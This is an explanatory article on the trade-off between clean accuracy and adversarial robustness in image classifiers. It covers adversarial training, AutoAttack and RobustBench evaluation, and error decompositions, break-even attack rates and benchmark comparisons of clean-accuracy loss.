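# Accuracy on natural images and adversarial robustness in image classifiers

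## Natural images, adversarial images and adversarial training

An image classifier is a program that takes the pixel values of a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "ship". The best classifiers are neural networks. Software can change a picture so slightly that its content stays obvious to people, but a network trained in the ordinary way labels it wrongly. Some training methods make networks resist such changes, but networks trained with them usually make more mistakes on unaltered pictures. Researchers call this pattern the robustness–accuracy trade-off, and they disagree about its cause.

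### Classifiers, test sets and datasets

A neural network computes a score for every label from the pixel values and a large set of adjustable numbers called weights, written θ. The label with the highest score is the network's answer. During training, a program feeds the network small batches of labelled pictures, uses a loss function to measure how wrong the scores are, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the correct label. It is near zero for a confident right answer and very large for a confident wrong one.

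A network can memorise its training pictures, so developers keep a test set out of training. A natural image is an unmodified picture from the dataset or the camera. Clean accuracy is the share of natural test images that a model labels correctly. Some papers call it "standard accuracy" or "natural accuracy".

Most of the research uses three datasets, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. *Rethinking Invariance Regularization in Adversarial Training to Improve Robustness-Accuracy Trade-off* (Waseda, Chang and Echizen, 2024) lists CIFAR-10 as having 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images in ten classes, each image 32 by 32 pixels. CIFAR-100 has the same image size and counts but 100 classes, which leaves about 500 training images per class instead of 5,000. ImageNet is far larger, and *Can We Rely on AI?* (2023) describes a network trained on over a million of its photographs to classify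 images into 1,000 categories.

### Adversarial images

An adversarial image is a natural image with a small change chosen to make a classifier mislabel it. Szegedy and colleagues first reported the effect in neural networks in 2013, and researchers still study it. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) opens with two pictures of a panda that look the same to the human eye, but a network recognises the panda in only one of them.

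Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, gave a well-known demonstration with a photograph of a washing machine. They made two altered versions, changing no pixel value by more than 4 steps in one and 8 in the other, on the usual scale from 0 to 255. They then printed the original and both altered versions and viewed the prints through an image-recognition app on a phone. The app labelled the clean print "washer" and got both altered prints wrong, although the team had made the changes without access to the app's model. Researchers usually rescale pixel values to run from 0 to 1 and write the limit of 8 steps as ε = 8/255.

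Random noise does far less harm than an adversarial perturbation of the same size. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, explained why using a linear classifier, which multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the results. If there are $n$ pixel values and the weights have average absolute value $m$, an attacker can shift the total by $\varepsilon m n$ by raising each value by $\varepsilon$ where its weight is positive and lowering it by $\varepsilon$ where its weight is negative. A CIFAR image has three colour values at each of 1,024 pixels, so $n$ is 3,072, and many small changes add up to a large one. Random changes mostly cancel, and their expected effect on the total is zero. Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave linearly enough for the same attack to work, and their one-step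 version fooled a wide range of networks.

### Norms and budgets

To compare defences, researchers have to fix how much an attacker may change. They write the change as a vector δ with one entry per pixel value, measure its size with a norm, and set a perturbation budget ε that the size may not exceed. Two norms dominate:

$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i| \qquad\qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2}$$

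The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value. The ℓ2 norm is the straight-line distance between the original and altered images, which combines the changes across the whole image. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) adopted the now-usual budgets of 8/255 in ℓ∞ or 0.5 in ℓ2 for the CIFAR datasets, and 4/255 in ℓ∞ for ImageNet. Larger images need a larger ℓ2 budget, and *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) used 3 for ImageNet.

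Under the ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, an attacker can change all 3,072 values of a CIFAR image by up to 8 steps each. The ℓ2 budget of 0.5 allows the attacker to change a single value by half its full range, or every value by only about 2.3 steps. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) therefore treats the ℓ2 setting as the weaker threat.

Changes at the top of this range can be noticeable, although many papers call changes within these budgets imperceptible. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) includes a survey in which people had to spot altered pictures. Its instructions present 8/255 as the example of a "highly perturbed" image and 1/255 as the one that may be difficult to notice. The budget is meant to be small enough that no change within it alters the correct label, which is a weaker requirement than invisibility.

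### Standard risk and adversarial risk

With a budget in place, the two goals of training differ by a single symbol. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, set them side by side. The first is the standard risk:

$$R_{\text{std}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\,\mathcal{L}(x,y;\theta)\,\big]$$

In words: draw a picture $x$ and its correct label $y$ at random from the distribution $\mathcal{D}$ of pictures that the classifier will face, compute the loss of the model with weights θ, and take the average over all such draws. The second is the adversarial risk:

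$$R_{\text{adv}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\mathcal{L}(x+\delta,y;\theta)\Big], \qquad \Delta = \{\delta : \|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon\}$$

This is the average, over images and their labels, of the largest loss that any change δ within the size limit can produce. The subscript $p$ denotes the norm in use.

Clean accuracy is the share of natural test images that the model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly whatever change the attacker makes within the budget. Because the attacker may also leave an image unchanged, any natural image that the model misclassifies lowers both measures, so robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy.

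### Adversarial training, step by step

Ordinary training lowers the standard risk and takes no account of the maximum inside the second formula. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, trained on the adversarial risk directly. Their method, adversarial training, has an inner search that attacks the current network and an outer update that repairs it. For the inner search they used projected gradient descent, or PGD:

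$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\Delta}\Big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_x \mathcal{L}(x^{t},y;\theta)\big)\Big)$$

For each training picture $x$, the program does the following.

1. It adds a random change within the budget, which gives the starting point $x^0$.
2. It holds the weights fixed and computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, that is, whether raising each pixel value would raise or lower the loss. Ordinary training computes the same kind of gradient for the weights.
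3. It moves every pixel value by a fixed step α in the direction that raises the loss. Only the sign of the gradient matters here. Under an ℓ∞ limit each pixel value has its own allowance, so there is nothing to save by moving some of them less.
4. It projects the result back into the budget (the Π in the formula): any value that has strayed too far from the original returns to the nearest permitted value. Then it goes back to the second step.

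On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of size 2 with a budget of 8, on the scale from 0 to 255. If the random start moves a pixel value from 120 to 125 and the gradient keeps pointing upwards, the next two steps take the value to 127 and then 129. Since 129 is 9 away from the original, the projection sets the value to 128, where it stays unless the gradient changes sign.

The outer update is then ordinary training on the altered picture. The program keeps the original label, computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, and adjusts the weights to lower the loss. The next batch needs a new search because the weights have changed and old attacks may no longer be the worst ones. In this basic version, the network trains only on altered pictures. Later methods such as TRADES also use the natural originals.

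The inner search may miss the true maximum, since the loss has many separate peaks within the budget. Mądry and colleagues tested this by restarting the search from 100,000 random points around each of several pictures. The peaks they found were far apart but nearly equal in height, with no extreme outliers. This is good evidence that other gradient-following attacks will not do much better, though a rare higher peak could still exist where gradients do not lead.

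The earliest practical version of adversarial training used one-step attacks, which take much less computation than multi-step attacks such as PGD. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on both natural images of handwritten digits and one-step attacks on them, and its error rate on attacked digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same size left that error rate at 86.2% or higher. But when Mądry and colleagues trained networks against one-step attacks with larger perturbation budgets, the networks overfitted to the narrow set of changes that such attacks produce and had no resistance to PGD.

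So the search needs several steps, and they account for most of the computation. Each step requires one forward pass through the network to get the loss and one backward pass to get the gradient, which is as much work as a whole iteration of ordinary training. With ten inner steps and one weight update, an iteration therefore takes eleven times as much computation. *Exploring Model Robustness with Adaptive Networks and Improved Adversarial Training* (2020) gives the general figure as K+1 times for K steps. *Adversarial Training for Free!* (2019) put the seven-step training of a large CIFAR-10 network at about four days on one graphics processor of the time. Newer hardware has since made training on small images much faster. Waseda and colleagues trained a small CIFAR-10 network in roughly two hours, using their own variant of adversarial training with ten inner steps.

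### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Robust accuracy is harder to measure than clean accuracy, which takes one pass over the test set. Measuring it exactly requires finding the worst-case perturbation of every image, which Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues note is intractable in general. Researchers therefore run an attack and count the images the network still classifies correctly. This gives only an upper bound, because a stronger attack might cause more errors. For example, the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues had 56.1% accuracy under a one-step attack, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty.

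Some defences defeat a particular attack without making the network any more robust. Croce and Hein examined a network whose scores were so large that the gradient of the cross-entropy loss rounded to zero for almost every pixel value. This left PGD with no direction to follow, so it found no adversarial images. Dividing all the scores by a constant restored the gradient without changing any of the network's answers, and showed that the network was still vulnerable.

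As long as each team chose and tuned its own attack, papers reported such errors as robustness. Croce and Hein then introduced AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that leaves the user nothing to tune. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size. One raises the cross-entropy loss, and the other raises a loss that does not depend on the scale of the scores, which deals with the vanishing gradient. The third attack looks for the smallest change that produces an error. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients and instead tries random changes, keeping those that help. A picture counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. Using all four matters because they often succeed on different pictures. Against one defence, the best single attack left 20.44% accuracy, and the four together left 18.50%.

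Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models with deterministic outputs. Robust accuracy was lower than the original paper had reported for all but one model, and more than 10 percentage points lower for 13 of them. One defence fell from a reported 32.32% to 0.28%. AutoAttack still gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy, and Croce and Hein offered it as the minimum test for a new defence.

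Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues launched RobustBench, a public leaderboard built on this test, in 2020. For each model, it records the clean accuracy, the robust accuracy under AutoAttack, any lower robust accuracy under another attack, the network design, the publication venue and whether the developers used extra training data. It excludes classifiers with zero gradients, random outputs or an optimisation loop at test time, because these features often block standard attacks but add little real robustness. An early copy of the leaderboard, RobustBench's *A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness*, also lists one undefended CIFAR-10 network for comparison, with 94.78% clean and 0.00% robust accuracy. By July 2026, Bunzel could draw on 186 robust models from the site, the newest from 2024. The most robust CIFAR-10 model among them has 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared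 with 44.04% for the network of Mądry and colleagues.

### One network design, trained both ways

In slides for the ICLR 2025 conference, Waseda and colleagues compare two CIFAR-10 classifiers that both use ResNet-18, a common 18-layer network. The one with standard training scores 94.17% on natural images and 0.00% under attack, while the adversarially trained one scores 82.45% and 50.04%. On the 10,000 natural test images, this means 583 errors for the standard network and 1,755 for the adversarially trained one. The slides do not specify which attack was used, but it was probably weaker than AutoAttack, because in the accompanying paper a ResNet-18 with the same kind of training scores 83.77% on natural images and only 42.42% under AutoAttack.

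## Why accuracy on natural images is measured separately

Adversarial training tripled ResNet-18's mistakes on natural images and raised its accuracy under attack from zero to about 50%. Whether the gain justifies the extra mistakes depends on how much each kind of accuracy matters to the classifier's users, so they need to know both.

### Stability without correctness

A classifier can easily resist attack if it doesn't have to be accurate. *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation* (2021) gives the example of a classifier that outputs "dogs" for every input, which is useless even though no attacker can change its answer. *Analyzing the Robustness of Nearest Neighbors to Adversarial Examples* (2017) makes the more general point that only a constant classifier can keep its answer the same under all changes smaller than some fixed size, at every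 possible input. Any other classifier has a boundary between two answers, and a tiny change to an input beside that boundary can change the answer.

The nearest-neighbours paper's measure, "astuteness", therefore covers only inputs that the classifier is likely to receive, and counts only correct answers. It is another name for robust accuracy. The classifier that always answers "dog" has an astuteness of 10% on CIFAR-10, because a tenth of the test images show dogs.

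### Natural error and boundary error

Robust accuracy still mixes two kinds of failure. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, separated them for a classifier with two labels, +1 and −1. The classifier computes a score $f(x)$ and answers with its sign, so the answer is right when $f(x)\,y > 0$. Write $X'$ for any input within distance ε of $X$. The three error rates are then:

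$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{nat}} = \Pr\big[f(X)Y \le 0\big]$$

$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{rob}} = \Pr\big[\text{some } X' \text{ has } f(X')Y \le 0\big]$$

$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{bdy}} = \Pr\big[f(X)Y > 0 \text{ and some } X' \text{ has } f(X)f(X') \le 0\big]$$

Natural error is 100% minus clean accuracy, and robust error is 100% minus robust accuracy. Boundary error is the share of inputs that the classifier gets right but that are close enough to the decision boundary for a permitted change to move them across it.

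To see how they fit together, take any input that counts towards the robust error. If the classifier already mislabels it unaltered, it is a natural error. Otherwise $f(X)$ has the same sign as $Y$, and some $X'$ has a score of the opposite sign (or zero), which is the condition for a boundary error. No input can be in both groups, and every member of either group is a robust error, so:

$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{rob}} = \mathcal{R}_{\text{nat}} + \mathcal{R}_{\text{bdy}}$$

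The same split works for any number of labels, because an input misclassified under attack was either misclassified already or classified correctly until the attack changed the prediction. The standard ResNet-18 has a robust error of 100%, made up of 5.83% natural error and 94.17% boundary error. The adversarially trained ResNet-18 has a robust error of 49.96%, made up of 17.55% natural error and 32.41% boundary error.

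Two models can have the same robust error but very different natural and boundary errors. Suppose model A has 10% natural error and 40% boundary error, and model B has 40% and 10%. Both have 50% robust accuracy, but on 10,000 unmodified photographs, A makes 1,000 mistakes and B makes 4,000. Differences between real models are smaller but still large. When Waseda and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with three different methods, accuracy under AutoAttack was 48.54%, 48.85% and 49.02%, while clean accuracy was 81.25%, 85.00% and 87.82%.

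Zhang and colleagues give a more extreme toy example. Inputs are points spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the correct label switches every ε along the line. A classifier that labels every point correctly has no natural error, but its robust error is 100% because an attacker can move any point across a label boundary. A classifier that always outputs "positive" has natural and robust errors of 50%. Anyone who chose by robust error alone would pick the constant classifier. The example is contrived because the attacker can move a point to where the other label is correct, which perturbation budgets for images are meant to prevent.

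### How often inputs come from an attacker

There is still a reasonable case for using one number, since robust error already includes every natural error. *Analyzing the Robustness of Nearest Neighbors to Adversarial Examples* argues that astuteness is the better measure for anyone who wants both accuracy and robustness. This is correct if an attacker controls every input, and in that case models A and B are equally good.

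Most systems also receive inputs that nobody has tampered with. Suppose an attacker alters a share $q$ of the inputs, always at full strength, and leaves the rest alone. The expected error rate is

$$(1-q)\,\mathcal{R}_{\text{nat}} + q\,\mathcal{R}_{\text{rob}} = \mathcal{R}_{\text{nat}} + q\,\mathcal{R}_{\text{bdy}}$$

Natural errors count in full for any value of $q$, while boundary errors count in proportion to $q$. Robust error weights the two equally, which is correct only when $q = 1$.

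Putting in the ResNet-18 figures from the slides by Waseda and colleagues gives the expected number of errors per 10,000 images:

| Share of inputs attacked | Standard model | Adversarially trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 583 | 1,755 |
| 1% | 677 | 1,787 |
| 10% | 1,525 | 2,079 |
| 19% | 2,372 | 2,371 |
| 30% | 3,408 | 2,727 |
| 100% | 10,000 | 4,996 |

The break-even point is the rise in natural error divided by the fall in boundary error:

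$$q^* = \frac{17.55 - 5.83}{94.17 - 32.41} = \frac{11.72}{61.76} \approx 19\%$$

If all errors are equally bad, the robust model is the better choice only when attackers alter more than about 19% of the inputs. This threshold barely changes with a stronger attack, rising to just under 20% with the accompanying paper's AutoAttack results for a similar network. Higher accuracy on natural images lowers it substantially, to about 11% for the method that reached 87.82% on natural images and 49.02% under attack.

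In *When Should You Defend Your Classifier?*, Samsinger, Merkle and colleagues (2021) did the same calculation for the larger CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues and got about 17%. They complain that most papers on attacks and defences assume either that every input is adversarial or that none is.

The threshold also depends on what errors cost. If a mistake on an attacked input costs $k$ times as much as an ordinary mistake, the adversarially trained ResNet-18 wins when

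$$\frac{q}{1-q} > \frac{11.72}{50.04\,k}$$

With $k = 10$ the threshold falls to 2.3% of inputs, and with $k = 100$ to 0.23%. Ratios of that size are plausible in some settings. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2023) compares two loans that a model approved by mistake. An ordinary borrower may return the money or a court may compel repayment, but a fraudster may already have moved it to a country that will not cooperate.

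Even so, Raff and colleagues advise most companies against building robust models. In their example, a standard model is 95% accurate, 1% of inputs are attacks and all errors are equally serious. A robust model then needs at least 94.05% accuracy to be worth having, even if it defeats every attack. That allows a loss of 0.95 percentage points, and the ResNet-18 lost about twelve times as much. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a set of recommendations for testing defences, asks researchers to report clean accuracy for a similar reason. If attacks are unlikely and the errors they cause do little harm, any loss of clean accuracy may be unacceptable.

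All these calculations treat $q$ as fixed, which is a weakness because attackers choose their targets and a defence may deter them. Samsinger and colleagues model a game in which the attacker weighs the gain from a successful attack against the cost of making it and the penalty for failure. An attack on the standard ResNet-18 always works, and one on the robust version works half the time, so some attacks would be worthwhile only against the standard model. In the limiting case where the robust model deters every attacker, its error rate stays at 17.55%, and it makes fewer errors than the standard model if attackers would alter more than 11.72/94.17, or about 12%, of the standard model's inputs. Samsinger and colleagues conclude that the largest share of inputs an attacker can control may be the most influential factor in practice.

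Estimates of that share are hard to find. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) cites earlier work that found no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to evade an intrusion detector. This is weak evidence about image classifiers, because intrusion detectors monitor network traffic, which an attacker has far less freedom to alter than a photograph.

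The calculation requires the clean accuracy of a comparable standard model as well as the robust model's two figures. Bunzel points out that if a paper reports only a clean accuracy of 84%, an organisation can't tell whether it would be giving up 2 points or 10.

### Three ways to state the design goal

Researchers combine the two criteria in three main ways. The differences are easiest to see on real models, and Waseda and colleagues compiled results for sixteen training methods on CIFAR-10, all with the same network design (WideResNet-34-10). These are the four that no other method in the list beats on both measures, with the methods' abbreviated names:

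| Method | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| AR-AT | 90.81% | 50.77% | 141.58 |
| AR-AT+SWA | 90.06% | 54.03% | 144.09 |
| AT+HF | 87.53% | 55.58% | 143.11 |
| TRADES+AWP+Rand | 86.10% | 57.10% | 143.20 |

A designer can combine the two accuracies in a weighted sum, maximising $(1-w)$ times clean accuracy plus $w$ times robust accuracy. If errors are equally bad on clean and attacked inputs, the right $w$ is the share of inputs that are attacked. Zhang and colleagues suggest weighting natural and boundary error, and their training method TRADES optimises a smooth version of such a sum. To compare finished models, many papers add the two accuracies, as Waseda and colleagues did "following common practice". Equal weights assume that half of all inputs are attacked, which is a strong default assumption. Which of these four models ranks first depends on $w$. AR-AT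 is best for $w$ below about 19%, AR-AT+SWA from there to about 56%, and TRADES+AWP+Rand above that.

**Robustness subject to a floor on clean accuracy.** *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) seeks the most robust classifier among those with strong performance on natural data. In terms of the two risks from the previous section:

$$\min_\theta R_{\text{adv}}(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad R_{\text{std}}(\theta) \le c$$

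The designer chooses the limit $c$, and can also do the reverse, minimising standard risk under a limit on adversarial risk. Limiting standard risk suits a product that must reach a known accuracy to be usable. If clean accuracy must be at least 90%, the choice from the table is AR-AT+SWA, and if it must be at least 87%, the choice is AT+HF. Such limits are hard to enforce during training. The 2025 work uses duality, which adds an adjustable penalty for breaking the limit and so turns the problem back into a kind of weighted sum. Zhao and Kronqvist (2024), in *A constrained optimization approach to improve robustness of neural networks*, start instead from a trained network. They look for the smallest change to its weights that makes it classify a small set of adversarial images correctly, hoping to keep its clean accuracy nearly intact.

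The **Pareto frontier**, a term from economics and engineering, is the set of models that no other model beats on both measures. *Closing the Gap* (2023) calls a setting of a defence Pareto optimal if no other setting improves clean and robust accuracy at once, and *Pareto Adversarial Robustness* (2021) extends the idea to several kinds of robustness alongside natural accuracy. Finding the frontier doesn't require guessing attack rates. The frontier excludes twelve of the sixteen methods but gives no basis for choosing among the remaining four.

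The frontier can also contain models that don't have the highest weighted sum at any weight. For example, at every weight, AT+HF scores lower than either AR-AT+SWA or TRADES+AWP+Rand. But AT+HF is the right choice for a designer who needs at least 87% clean accuracy and as much robustness as possible, and searching only by varying the weight could miss it.

### Adversarial training in robots

Robots provide a direct test of the trade-off between accuracy and robustness, because lost accuracy shows up as crashes and misread commands. In *Adversarial Training is Not Ready for Robot Learning*, Lechner, Hasani and colleagues (2021) built a wheeled robot that a person switches on and off with hand gestures, which a ResNet-50 network reads from a camera. They trained the network with budgets of 0 (standard training), 1 and 2 steps out of 255, and clean validation accuracy fell from 98.4% to 92.8%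 and then 71.9%. In seven test scenarios, the three networks misread 2, 2 and 18 gestures in ways that changed what the robot was doing. Neither of the other networks did better than the standard one in ordinary use, although a change of 2 steps per pixel value could make the standard network read a stop command as an activation.

Better training methods and larger networks soon appeared, so Lechner, Amini and colleagues (2022) tried again with 456 models on three tasks in *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning*. In the driving task, the networks steered a simulated car using its camera view, and the team counted how often the car left the road. They tested each combination of model and training budget on 200 runs in summer and winter conditions, like those in the training data, and 200 in autumn or at night. Most standard models completed all 200 summer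 and winter runs without a crash. No model trained with a large budget could drive safely, and adversarial training made results much worse in the unfamiliar conditions, especially in autumn.

The gesture task had only 2,029 images for training and validation, plus a separate test set of 459 collected to resemble real use. With standard training, ResNet-50 scored 93.5% on this test set. Adversarial training with a budget of 1 lowered this to 86.1%, and a budget of 8 lowered it to 51.8%. Experience with the physical robot suggested that it needed a validation accuracy above 90% to work acceptably. The third task was steering by laser scanner, with training that guarantees the robot will never drive forward into an obstacle directly ahead. This task required about 80% accuracy, which the standard networks reached, but the best network with a guarantee scored 78.7%.

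Lechner and colleagues concluded that the harm to ordinary accuracy still outweighed the gain in robustness by an order of magnitude. Their driving runs had no attacker, so $q = 0$ in the calculation above, and any loss of clean accuracy is a net loss. The study is therefore good evidence about the harm from adversarial training in normal operation, but it cannot show what a robot under frequent attack would need.

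In one case, adversarial training improved test accuracy. A large vision transformer (a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches) scored 88.9% on the new gesture test set when trained with a budget of 8 and a technique that also perturbs the network's weights, compared with 85.9% after standard training. Its robust accuracy on the validation images rose from 20.8% to 89.7%. The best model with standard training, a much smaller transformer, still scored higher on the test set, at 94.1%, but Lechner and colleagues took the improvement as a sign that larger models and better training together might close the gap.

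## How much clean accuracy robust models lose

The ResNet-18 in the slides by Waseda and colleagues lost 11.7 percentage points of clean accuracy to adversarial training, but that is one small network and one training method. Bunzel measured the loss for all 186 robust models on RobustBench. They fall into four settings: CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 (98 models), CIFAR-10 with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 (20), CIFAR-100 with 8/255 (38) and ImageNet with 4/255 (30). The clean-accuracy gap is the robust model's clean accuracy minus that of a standard model:

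$$\Delta_{\text{clean}} = a_{\text{robust}} - a_{\text{standard}}$$

A gap of −5 means the robust model misclassifies five more natural images per hundred than the standard model. The choice of standard model greatly affects the gap, so Bunzel used several.

### The gap against five baselines

The accuracy gap between a robust model and the best standard model on record is the total accuracy that a user gives up by choosing the robust one. Bunzel took the records from Papers with Code, a website that ranked published results. The records are 99.50% for CIFAR-10, 96.08% for CIFAR-100 and 91.00% for ImageNet. This gap has several causes, because the record holders also have different designs and were often trained on far more images. Two other baselines are the best standard model published up to the same year as the robust model, which excludes later progress, and the median entry, which represents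 a typical published model.

Comparing each robust model with a standard network of the same design removes differences in architecture, so the remaining gap is closer to the effect of adversarial training. Many designs had no published accuracy for a standard network, so Bunzel substituted a related one, such as WideResNet-40-8 for the larger WideResNet-70-16. The last column below excludes the substitutes and gives the number of models that remain.

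| Setting | Best standard model | Best up to same year | Median standard model | Same or related design | Same design only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | −12.0 | −11.9 | −11.4 | −7.6 | −7.9 (41) |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | −7.7 | −7.7 | −7.1 | −3.5 | −4.0 (9) |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | −29.5 | −29.4 | −24.3 | −17.5 | −14.0 (10) |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | −17.9 | −17.8 | −9.5 | −8.5 | −8.5 (30) |

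All the means are negative. Matching the year makes almost no difference because the records came early. Standard accuracy on CIFAR-10 had already reached 99.37% by 2019. Using the median as the baseline nearly halves the gap on ImageNet, because the entries on Papers with Code range from 38.1%, for a model that saw only a few examples of each class, to 91.0%. Comparing models of the same design removes about a third of the gap to the record on CIFAR-10 with the ℓ∞ budget.

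These are averages over a whole leaderboard, including old and unusual models. The largest gap, 54.8 points, is for a five-layer CIFAR-10 network with 44.73% clean accuracy. Its developers accepted that loss in return for a proof that no attack within the budget can push its accuracy below 32.24%. The ten most robust models in each setting are a better guide to what a designer would lose today. On average, their clean accuracy is below the record by 5.9 points on CIFAR-10 with ℓ∞, 5.7 on CIFAR-10 with ℓ2, 21.2 on CIFAR-100 and 13.1 on ImageNet. The mean clean accuracy of the ImageNet entries rose from 62.6% for 2019 to 77.4% for 2024.

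### How the choice of baseline changes the apparent cost

The top model on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 leaderboard is a WideResNet-94-16 that learned partly from 300 million computer-generated images. It has 93.68% clean and 73.71% robust accuracy. Three reasonable baselines give three quite different costs:

| Baseline | Clean accuracy | Loss in points | Break-even share of attacked inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
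| WideResNet-28-10, RobustBench's own copy | 94.78% | 1.1 | 1.5% |
| WideResNet-28-10, published figure used by Bunzel | 96.00% | 2.3 | 3.1% |
| Best on Papers with Code | 99.50% | 5.8 | 7.3% |

The last column repeats the calculation that gave 19% for the ResNet-18, assuming that the standard model gets every attacked image wrong. The required share of attacks is far lower for this network, but it still varies by a factor of five depending on the baseline. The two WideResNet-28-10 figures are for the same design, so the 1.2 points between them must come from how each team trained it, and a carelessly trained baseline can halve the loss a team reports.

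The loss looks even smaller if the baseline is itself a robust model. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) presents an add-on for robust networks and reports a "modest decrease in clean accuracy compared to the vanilla backbone". The backbone appears to be an already adversarially trained network. If so, the reported decrease covers only the loss from the add-on and excludes the larger loss from adversarial training.

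Bunzel doesn't suspect bad faith. Robustness researchers write for one another, compare their work with earlier robust models, and favour designs such as WideResNet-70-16 that rarely appear on standard leaderboards. The right baseline depends on the question. Someone choosing a model for a product should compare it with the best standard model the product could run. An explanation of the trade-off has to account for the gap between robust and standard models of the same design, because an older design would lower accuracy with or without adversarial training.

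### Weak points in the VanillaBench figures

Of the 184 models with a design-matched baseline, 94 have a substitute baseline, and some of the substitutes on CIFAR-100 look wrong. Bunzel puts one WideResNet-70-16 with 75.13% clean accuracy 20.21 points below its baseline, which implies a baseline of 95.34%. That is the accuracy of WideResNet-40-8 on CIFAR-10, and it is very unlikely to be right for CIFAR-100, where the published figure for WideResNet-28-10 is 80.75%. The largest design-matched gap on CIFAR-100, −34.48 points, implies the same baseline for a WideResNet-70-16 that RobustBench lists with 60.86% clean accuracy. Measured against 80.75%, these two networks lose 5.6 and 19.9 points. The mean gap of −17.5 points is therefore probably too large, and −14.0 is the safer figure, although it is based on only ten models.

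Other problems make the gap look smaller than it is. Two networks with the same design can still differ in training. Many of the strongest robust models learned from millions of generated images, which the published standard baselines did not have. A standard WideResNet trained with the same extra images might well score higher, which would widen the gap. For ImageNet, Bunzel used the original published versions of the standard networks, not the later ones with an improved training recipe. All 30 ImageNet matches count as exact, even though some of the robust networks have modified designs.

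The records from Papers with Code are incomplete. The site lists 93.57% as the best CIFAR-10 accuracy up to 2018, but Bunzel cites 96.0% from the original work on WideResNets, published in 2016. Later curators trimmed the site's lists, leaving only 20 to 22 standard entries for each CIFAR dataset. Bunzel also tried to exclude standard models trained on extra data, but the best accuracy stayed the same in all four settings. The top ImageNet model was still CoCa, a large model trained on images and text, so the site's labels probably miss many models that used extra data.

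Bunzel reports two robust models with higher clean accuracy than their design-matched baselines, by 0.40 points on CIFAR-10 with the ℓ2 budget and by 0.39 points on ImageNet. These are the largest leads in their settings, and another ℓ2 model leads by 0.17 points. Both ℓ2 leads are over substitute baselines. Among exact matches in that setting, the closest robust model is 0.84 points behind its baseline. Leads this small prove little because two versions of one standard network can differ by 1.2 points.

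The remaining faults are smaller, and none comes close to reversing the sign of a mean. One figure caption gives the clean accuracy of every robust CIFAR-10 model as below 64%, but the table beside it has a mean of 87.49%. The tables are more reliable because they agree with RobustBench's entries. Four of the 98 CIFAR-10 models have under 2% robust accuracy and can hardly be called robust, but dropping them would move the mean gap by less than 0.2 points.

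### The most robust models

Networks modified with MeanSparse rank first in all four settings in Bunzel's data, which orders models by their AutoAttack results. MeanSparse takes an adversarially trained network and adds an operation to its activation functions, the simple non-linear steps between layers. The operation removes small variations of each internal feature around its average. Adversarial perturbations work largely through these variations, which contribute little to accuracy on natural images, so removing them should weaken the attack with almost no loss of that accuracy.

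Stronger attacks have since removed MeanSparse's apparent gain on the CIFAR datasets, so on present evidence it makes neither network more robust. Its flattening operation blocks some of the gradients that AutoAttack follows, but an attacker can get around this by computing gradients through a smooth approximation of the operation. According to RobustBench, such an attack lowers the CIFAR-10 model's robust accuracy from 75.28% to 73.10%, below the 73.71% of the same network without MeanSparse. On CIFAR-100, it lowers robust accuracy from 44.78% to 42.25%, compared with 42.66% for the unmodified network.

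VanillaBench leaves out some stronger models published outside RobustBench. Wu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, trained ViT-L/2, a large vision transformer, with 50 million generated images. For ImageNet, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, trained ViT-g/14, a transformer with a billion weights, on more than a billion web images. The table gives the lowest robust accuracy on record for each model, with the gap to the best standard model.

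| Dataset | Robust model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Gap to record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | WideResNet-94-16 | 93.68% | 73.71% | −5.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | WideResNet-94-16 with MeanSparse | 93.60% | 73.10% | −5.9 |
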